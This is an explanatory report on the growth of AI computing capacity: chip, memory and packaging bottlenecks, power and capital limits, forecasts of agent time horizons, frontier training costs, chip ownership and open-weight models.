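Developers can use the same GPUs for pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving customers, so using a chip for one leaves less time for the others. Demand for inference seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4× a year, while the number of tokens providers process has grown about 10×. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on context length. Epoch AI puts potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

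Those supply figures assume that all the chips serve customers, but some are used for training, which makes the shortage worse. The demand figures are rough, because token counts combine small and large models and are weak evidence of what customers would pay for. But there are signs of scarcity. Anthropic has reduced usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Developers' own staff also compete with customers for chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

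A popular model soon uses more compute serving users than it used in training. Serving takes a third as much compute per token as training, so the totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, that is 150 trillion. Google has reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. At that rate, a single model would reach 150 trillion in about a day and a half, although Google probably handles much of this traffic with small models and reuses cached results.

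Developers who expect a model to be heavily used have a reason to make it smaller and train it on more text than would minimize training compute. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling law, a model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text. Training it would take 30% more compute, but serving each token would take half as much, so the smaller model would use less compute overall after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. It would also need half the memory for its weights and half the operations for each reinforcement learning attempt.

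## How long compute can keep growing, and what a slowdown would do

Developers can expand training and inference together only if manufacturers keep making more AI chips. The world's computing capacity is growing fast, but frontier training compute has grown faster. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only by using a larger share of it, and that share can't rise indefinitely.

### From design to finished chip

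Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC for manufacturing. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. It prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, which it cuts into dies. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, but expects demand to exceed even that.

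SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips. TSMC combines the memory with the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. In its main packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), it mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Existing factories can therefore respond to an order within months, but new ones take years to build.

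### Packaging ran short first, then memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies bottlenecks mainly by estimating how much of each component Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed. In late 2024 and early 2025, these four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC expanded quickly, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and the four companies' share fell to 80–85%. By then memory had become scarce, and the same companies bought nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025.

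Epoch AI estimates that across 2025 the four used more than 90% of both HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. The high shares don't prove that HBM or CoWoS was scarce, because hardly anyone else buys them, and AI chip designers would use most of the supply even if it were plentiful. The low share for logic is more informative, because it means AI designers could get more dies by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. The exact timing of the switch from packaging to memory is uncertain, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* warns that its quarterly estimates are less reliable than its annual ones.

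Prices and contracts are better evidence that memory was the main limit in 2026. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter, up from 47% a year earlier. Long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers want about twice as much HBM as the company can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian news report. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

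Memory makers' customers are acting as if memory is scarce, so the evidence doesn't come only from the makers, who have an interest in saying so. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on chip components also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

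Packaging became easier to get during 2026. The analyst firm TrendForce expected the shortfall in CoWoS packaging to narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end (techsoda, 2026, *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*).

Logic dies may be the next bottleneck. Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's 3 nm process, which was already short of capacity in April 2026. TSMC's additional 3 nm factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan will start production between early 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's Chinese-language report *供不應求 台積電3奈米全球大擴產 衝刺先進封裝*. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

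A rough calculation shows how long AI chip designers can keep taking wafers from other buyers. If the total computing capacity of new AI chips grows 2.5× a year and the chips from each wafer become 1.35 times as fast each year, designers need 1.85 times as many wafers every year. If the total supply of advanced wafers grows 30% a year, roughly in line with ASML's plans, AI's share rises from 12% in 2025 to about half in 2029, after which it could not double again.

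### Why training can't keep growing 5× a year

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia was ramping up sales of the H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Its data didn't yet include sales of Rubin, which brought Nvidia nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

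The 2.5× rate roughly matches the growth in spending multiplied by the improvement in chips. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year, which together give 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 44% of that growth, compared with 27% of the growth in compute for frontier training runs. The match is approximate because capital spending also pays for buildings and other equipment.

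Growth is faster for the leading developers than for the world, and fastest for their largest training runs:

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier language-model training runs | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | about 4× | 2024–2025 |
| World's total AI computing capacity | about 3× | 2025 |
| Capacity of new AI chips per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

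The figures for OpenAI and the world total come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If sales of new capacity keep growing 2.5× a year, the world total will eventually grow at that rate too.

A single training run still uses only a small fraction of the world's AI computing capacity. At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2 × 10^29 operations on 16-bit numbers, 400 times the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4. If training runs grow 5× a year and the world's capacity grows 2.5×, the largest run's share would double every year, taking more than eight years to rise from 1/400 to all of it.

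The size of individual sites is a much tighter limit. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4, a run would reach 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by then. At 40% utilisation, these could perform only about 1.2 × 10^28 16-bit operations in 90 days. Training with 8-bit numbers would nearly close the gap. Otherwise, the developer would have to combine several sites or train for longer, and run lengths are already approaching their practical limit.

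Leading developers also can't keep outgrowing the rest of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational capacity at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's capacity triples, their share grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. If the world's capacity grows only 2.5× a year, they would need all of it after 3.4 years.

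In practice, growth would slow before then, because other companies also need chips and would bid against the developers. The developers' compute could then grow only as fast as the industry's, unless chip makers expanded production faster.

### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5× a year, down from about 3× a year over the previous two years. Its computing capacity would grow faster than its power capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt.

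Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the rated power of the chips it tracked worldwide at over 10 gigawatts around the end of 2025. A data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which brings the total to over 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds that the power needed per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because speed per watt and speed per dollar have improved at similar rates. Power demand therefore grows about as fast as spending. If both grew 70% a year, 20 gigawatts would become about 280 by the end of 2030, well over half of the average electricity consumption of the United States today.

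A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies that want one in 2028 have to start in 2026. Better chips can offset only part of the growth in power demand. If training compute grows 5× a year, speed per watt grows 1.4× a year and training runs stay the same length, the largest run will need 3.6× more power each year. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading clusters grew much more slowly between 2019 and 2025, doubling every 13 months.

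### Capital

Spending on AI data centres and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI. It already took up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion. They can keep increasing it by 70% a year only if their profits grow about as fast or if they raise money from outside investors or lenders.

Some of the outside money already depends on suppliers' credit. Nvidia has provided $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, according to Tom's Hardware.

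If performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, buyers would have to spend 2.7× as much each year to increase the capacity of new chips 4× a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

The present growth rate of 2.5× a year looks affordable for somewhat longer. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. If performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, Nvidia's customers would get about 2.6 times as much computing capacity as the year before. But Nvidia plans to raise its prices to cover higher component costs, so the increase may be smaller.

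### The physical limit on efficiency

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that processors using CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly all processors, could perform at most about 200 times as many operations per unit of energy as 2023 chips.

If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, it would reach this limit around 2039, or around 2046 if it doubled only every three years. Progress would probably slow well before then, since part of the recent gain came from shorter number formats, which have little room left to shrink. The estimate is uncertain, and a different kind of circuit could have a different limit.

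Power and money are therefore likely to limit growth long before physics does. Even if chip makers delivered the whole 200-fold gain at once, it would cover only 3.3 years of growth at 5× a year.

### Forecasts that rely on hardware growth

Many forecasts of AI progress start with an estimate of how much compute developers will be able to afford. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report by Ajeya Cotra (2020), then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known example. Cotra estimated how much compute it might take to train an AI system that would transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The forecast then asks when a developer could afford that much:

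affordable compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a transformative AI system. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, and the resulting median date for such a system was around 2050.

The assumption about chips was reasonable but a little low. Epoch AI's longer-run estimates give doubling times of 2.1 to 2.5 years, while purchases from 2023 to 2025 imply 1.7 years. Over six years, the slowest of these rates gives a 5.3-fold gain and the fastest gives an 11.5-fold gain. That difference matters little in this forecast because its estimates of the compute required range from roughly 10^24 FLOP, based on the brain activity of a growing child, to 10^41 for all of evolution.

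AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) covers a much shorter period, so its assumptions about hardware matter more. It projects that chip efficiency will improve 1.35× a year and production will grow 1.65× a year. Together, these increase the world's AI computing capacity about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, capacity would have reached about 18 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were in operation. The forecast for that date was therefore close to Epoch AI's estimates, although Epoch AI's data show capacity starting lower and growing faster, by about 3× in 2025.

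Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether power, chip production, data or delays in communication between chips would stop training compute from growing 4× a year. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production were the tightest constraints. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, but only about 200 times as much power. The other factor of about 24 would come from three changes:

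- 4× from more energy-efficient chips
- 2× from 8-bit numbers
- 3× from longer training

A fourfold gain in efficiency over about six years means doubling every three years. Leading chips have recently improved faster, at about 1.4× a year, which would give 7.5× over six years. Training compute was on course in mid-2025. If it grew 4× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. The study also correctly identified packaging and HBM as the main constraints on chip production.

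None of the three forecasts relies on unusually fast improvement in chips. They differ far more in their estimates of how much developers will spend and how much compute advanced AI requires.

### If spending stopped growing

Compute would keep growing even if spending slowed, because companies would still add chips to the ones they already have, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

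Suppose the combined capacity of each year's new chips has grown 2.5× a year for a long time, and then spending stays flat while performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year. If no chips are retired, the world's total capacity would still grow 1.9× in the first year and 1.7× in the second. Growth would then gradually fall towards 1.49× a year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Improvements in performance per dollar, which now account for only part of the growth in compute, would eventually account for all of it.

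### How a slowdown could delay AI agents

Whitfill and colleagues calculate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete at a given success rate. Their model assumes that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

If F is a power law, a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, ε. The growth rate of Y is then:

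growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

The model also assumes that experiments limit algorithmic progress, so that A grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, this gives:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

The time horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

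To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family had nearly the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. For most of the models, the team inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope relating the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

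The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had too little text for their size. Correcting for this improved the fit to 95%. The estimated ε was about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. A developer would gain the same from two years of faster chips if the number of chips, the length of the run and the algorithms stayed the same.

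The test supports the power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only for two families.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI agents would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

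A slowdown delays longer time horizons more, because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after it begins. In mid-2025, the best models had time horizons of a little over two hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would have taken six more doublings, or three and a half years at the historical rate of one doubling every seven months. The later doublings fall in the period of slow growth, so they take much longer.

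The delays would be longer if the gains from compute continued to level off as they did for the largest AI models. In a version of the model that assumes this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

### What the model leaves out

Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast assumes no software intelligence explosion, in which AI-run research would speed up progress without more chips.

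In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and find that halving compute growth would still reduce time-horizon growth by about 45%. But this assumes that research staff keeps growing about 1.6× a year, and the number of AIs that do research could grow much faster.

In the same equations, extra research labour can offset the slowdown. With the appendix's value of 0.67 for the weight of labour in research, the effective workforce would have to grow about 5.5× a year to make up for halving the growth of compute. With a weight of one third, it would have to grow about 34× a year. Both figures assume that researchers can partly replace experiments, which remains uncertain.

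Recent data also cast doubt on the fixed ratio between compute and time horizon. The two grew at nearly the same rate at OpenAI between 2018 and 2025. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17× a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, or about 7× a year.

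OpenAI's computing capacity is also growing faster than the model's historical trend of about 3.3× a year, but by much less. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025 and expects about the same for 2026, when OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch's figures include inference, which the model leaves out, so compute for research and training may have grown more slowly.

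On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon has recently grown about 1.4 to 2 times as fast as compute, rather than at about the same rate. Reasoning models are a likely cause, because reinforcement learning and longer answers improved agents without a matching increase in total compute. The ratio may return to its earlier level if this was a one-time gain, but it could keep rising if AI systems are already speeding up research.

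The faster trend could also bring a one-month time horizon before the projected slowdown begins. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One month is about three and a half doublings from 16 hours, so at one doubling every four months, agents would reach it in mid-2027, six years earlier than in the slowdown forecast. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to confirm that agents had reached one month.

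## The cost of frontier training and who can pay it

The most expensive publicly announced training run of 2023 cost about $40 million in chips and electricity. If the trend continues, the most expensive run will cost a billion dollars or more by late 2026. Better chips have made each operation cheaper, but developers have increased the number of operations faster than the price has fallen.

### What one training run costs

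A developer can reuse its chips after a training run, so charging their whole price to one model would overstate what the model cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, instead charge each run for the value that its chips lose while it lasts. They assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year because newer chips offer more for the same money. This gives:

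cost of run ≈ value per chip × number of chips × years of training × 0.32

A continuous rate of 0.32 per year corresponds to a 28% loss each year. The value per chip includes a share of the server and the network. The team estimates that adding the server multiplies the chip's price by 1.64 and adding the network multiplies the result by 1.23, so the chip makes up only about half of the hardware cost.

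Take 100,000 H100s that train for 90 days and perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 2025 price of $26,000, each chip comes to about $52,000 with its share of the server and network, and the whole cluster costs $5.2 billion. The run lasts a quarter of a year, so it costs:

$52,000 × 100,000 × 0.25 × 0.32 ≈ $420 million

Electricity adds little to the cost. If the cluster draws 150 megawatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill for 90 days is about $26 million.

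With this method, Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost $800 million, 20 times as much. A company that uses its chips for other work afterwards bears only the lower cost for the model, but a newcomer that couldn't rent chips would have to raise an amount closer to the higher one.

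Neither figure includes the building, the training data or the staff. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the team also estimated spending on experiments and researchers' pay. With equity included, staff made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra. Its paper lists 941 contributors, and the team had to guess what share of their time most of them spent on the model.

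These totals probably understate the cost of staying at the frontier. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. Epoch AI later estimated that final runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. OpenAI's total includes research that wasn't for any particular model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a company has to pay for that research too.

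### How fast the cost is rising

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. They estimated that the cost of the chips and energy used for training grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to 2023 (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×). Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high for each run but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5× a year. Growth was about 3× a year when they excluded models that Google trained on its own TPUs, whose cost outsiders have to estimate.

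Epoch AI now estimates on its dashboard that training costs grow 3.5× a year, but it gives no uncertainty interval or description of the method. Its other trends imply a similar figure. If the compute used to train frontier language models grows 5× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, cost should grow by 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4× a year.

Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in cost after a few years. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, costs would reach about $1 billion by November 2026 if they grew 2.4× a year, and about $4 billion if they grew 3.5× a year. GPT-4.5 fits the slower rate better. Epoch AI's estimates put its final training run at around $400 million at rental prices. GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, so the cost rose fivefold in just under two years, or 2.3× a year. But GPT-4.5 also used less training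 compute than the trend predicts, and one model isn't enough to show which rate is right.

Few organisations could afford much more of this growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated the trend in hardware purchases and projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use a $200 billion cluster, with $30 billion and $1 trillion as plausible extremes.

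### What share of spending goes to compute

Compute is the largest expense of every AI company that has published a breakdown or had one leaked. Epoch AI puts its share at 54–62% of total spending, but the detailed figures from Epoch AI give a somewhat wider range:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
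| Total spending | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| All compute | 70% | 57% | 62% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their IPO filings. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

All three companies spent more than they earned, so investors paid for part of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest laboratories are planning projects that would cost far more than their profits and perhaps more than they can raise themselves, but it concludes from Anthropic's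 case that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops compute from growing.

### The cost of using older chips

A developer that can't get the newest chips can still build a large cluster, but it has to pay more for the same amount of compute. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that older AI chips or general-purpose processors could cost tens to thousands of times as much for the same work, partly because these chips use more electricity per operation.

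Epoch AI's price data show a smaller penalty for chips that are only a few years old. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, the A100 of 2020 offers 0.64 times the performance per dollar and the GB300 of 2025 offers 2.33 times. A cluster as fast as 100,000 H100s, which cost $2.6 billion, would therefore require these chip purchases:

- A100: $2.6 billion / 0.64 = $4.1 billion
- GB300: $2.6 billion / 2.33 = $1.1 billion

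The A100s cost about 3.6 times as much as the GB300s, excluding electricity. That ratio is probably too high for most training, because Epoch AI's measure appears to use the GB300's 4-bit speed, and few developers can train a large model at 4 bits. At 16 bits, the GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster would need 40,000 GB300s. At roughly $42,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, and the A100s would cost about 2.4 times as much.

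The developer would also need about 317,000 A100s, eight times as many chips to house, connect and repair as with GB300s. At their rated power, the A100s would draw 127 megawatts and the GB300s 55. If we double both figures for cooling and other equipment, the extra electricity for a 90-day run on A100s would cost only about $25 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a site with a limited grid connection might not be able to supply that much power.

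The penalty is larger for older chips. The GB300 has a 37-fold advantage per dollar over the P100 from 2016, which is within the range Khan and Mann gave.

Epoch AI's prices are what buyers paid when each chip began to ship in large numbers. A used A100 at 40% of its original price would match the GB300 on purchase cost per unit of 16-bit performance, and a company that already owns A100s pays only to run them. Old chips are therefore a much bigger handicap for a developer that has to expand than for one that bought them years ago.

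This helps explain why leading chips stay in frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release. Epoch AI based that figure on only five designs, with lifespans from 2.3 to 4.5 years. It left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because that chip might be used again. The true median could therefore be longer.

### When old chips become more expensive

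Rental prices for AI chips can rise even as chip specifications improve. Observer reported that in November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rental rates for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

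"Up to twice" describes the largest increases rather than the average, and Nvidia benefits if customers believe its chips hold their value. But Epoch AI had already reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and it thought purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

An increase of this size makes the usual way of costing a training run unreliable. If a chip loses 28% of its value every year, its rent should fall by almost half in two years. A customer whose rent instead doubled at the end of a two-year contract would be paying nearly four times the predicted amount. The amortised cost of a run on Hopper chips then understates the run's true cost, because the developer could have rented the chips to someone else for much more.

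Rising rents favour companies that own chips or signed long contracts early, and hurt start-ups and universities that rent for one project at a time. Using a finished model became cheaper over the same period. Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in TPUs.

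Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five of them had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The shares in the table assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of world capacity | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2) | 11% | rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
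| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5) | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7) | 7% | rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6) | 6% | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | mostly its own |

Together the five used well under half of the world's capacity. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and both companies use many chips to select advertisements and other content. So although Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, Google DeepMind may have had no more than OpenAI.

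### The advantage of making your own chips

Google's TPUs give the company cheaper compute as well as more of it. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4, yet Cottier and colleagues estimate that it cost only three quarters as much to train. By these estimates, Google paid about a third as much per operation as OpenAI did.

That comparison depends on the value assigned to a TPU. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a GPU of similar performance would have sold for about $12,100. They used a value in between, $5,200. If they had used the GPU price, Gemini Ultra would have cost around $70 million, and Google's advantage per operation would shrink to about a quarter.

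Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit. Its gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, so customers paid roughly four times what its products cost to make. Google and Amazon avoid most of this markup, but they pay their own chip designers, a cost that Epoch AI's price comparison leaves out. A company has to use a very large number of chips before the savings cover that expense.

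Other developers can now share some of this advantage. Google rents out TPUs and has started to sell them through its partner Broadcom. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026, and that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. That equals half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025.

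### Depending on cloud contracts

Renting lets a developer reach the frontier without buying data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build and equip, more than eight times Anthropic's revenue in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of compute but own very little of what they use.

In return, they depend on companies that also compete with them. Anthropic rents compute from Google, which develops the Gemini models. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI suspects that this price includes a large premium. A supplier that needs its chips for its own models could charge more or decline to renew a contract.

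Developers reduce this risk by using several suppliers. OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave that April. Switching from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips takes work, because developers have to adapt and tune their software.

Smaller cloud companies often depend on their suppliers. According to Observer, Nvidia has $32 billion in agreements with specialist AI clouds that take effect only if those companies find financing and get their equipment running.

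### The position of universities

Universities can train models that were at the frontier a few years ago. At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 million grant pays for 500,000 H100 hours. At 40% utilisation, that provides about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 but about 1/700 of the estimate for Grok 4.

Government and university clusters are falling behind those of companies. The 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues found that speed grew 2.7× a year for companies and 1.9× for governments and universities. At those rates, the gap widens about eightfold in six years. Academic researchers can still study small models and analyse open-weight ones, but they can rarely check whether a result holds at the scale companies use.

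### Two effects of falling costs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes how cheaper compute and better algorithms affect competition. More developers can afford to train a model with a given capability, which the paper calls the *access effect*. Every developer can also train a better model with the same budget, which it calls the *performance effect*. Because the largest spenders benefit too, they tend to reach new capabilities first.

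If performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by 3× a year, the cost of that capability falls about 4.5× a year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $11 million in three years, but a developer that still had $1 billion could train with about 90 times as much effective compute as it can today.

Epoch AI counted how many notable models each year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The median since 2010 is three a year, and the number has grown only slowly. The number of models above any fixed level of compute grows much faster. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. One company may release several of these models, so the number of developers will grow more slowly.

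### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models spread capabilities faster than falling costs alone would, because anyone can download them without paying for training. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That is a gap of about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the frontier has recently risen 14 points a year.

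A four-month gap is surprisingly short given how little some open-weight developers spend. At the rates in their filings, Z.ai and MiniMax spent about 11 and 22 times less than Anthropic on compute for research and training in 2025. If costs fall 4.5× a year, falling costs alone would take 1.6 to 2 years to make up for those differences. These developers must have other advantages. They can copy methods that others have tested and train on text written by stronger models. They may also concentrate on the skills that benchmarks measure, in which case the real gap is larger than four months.

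Followers may also find it hard to pay for larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A model that anyone can download can still be expensive to run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, which exceeds the combined memory of six H100s. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier performance within a year.

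### Will small models catch up?

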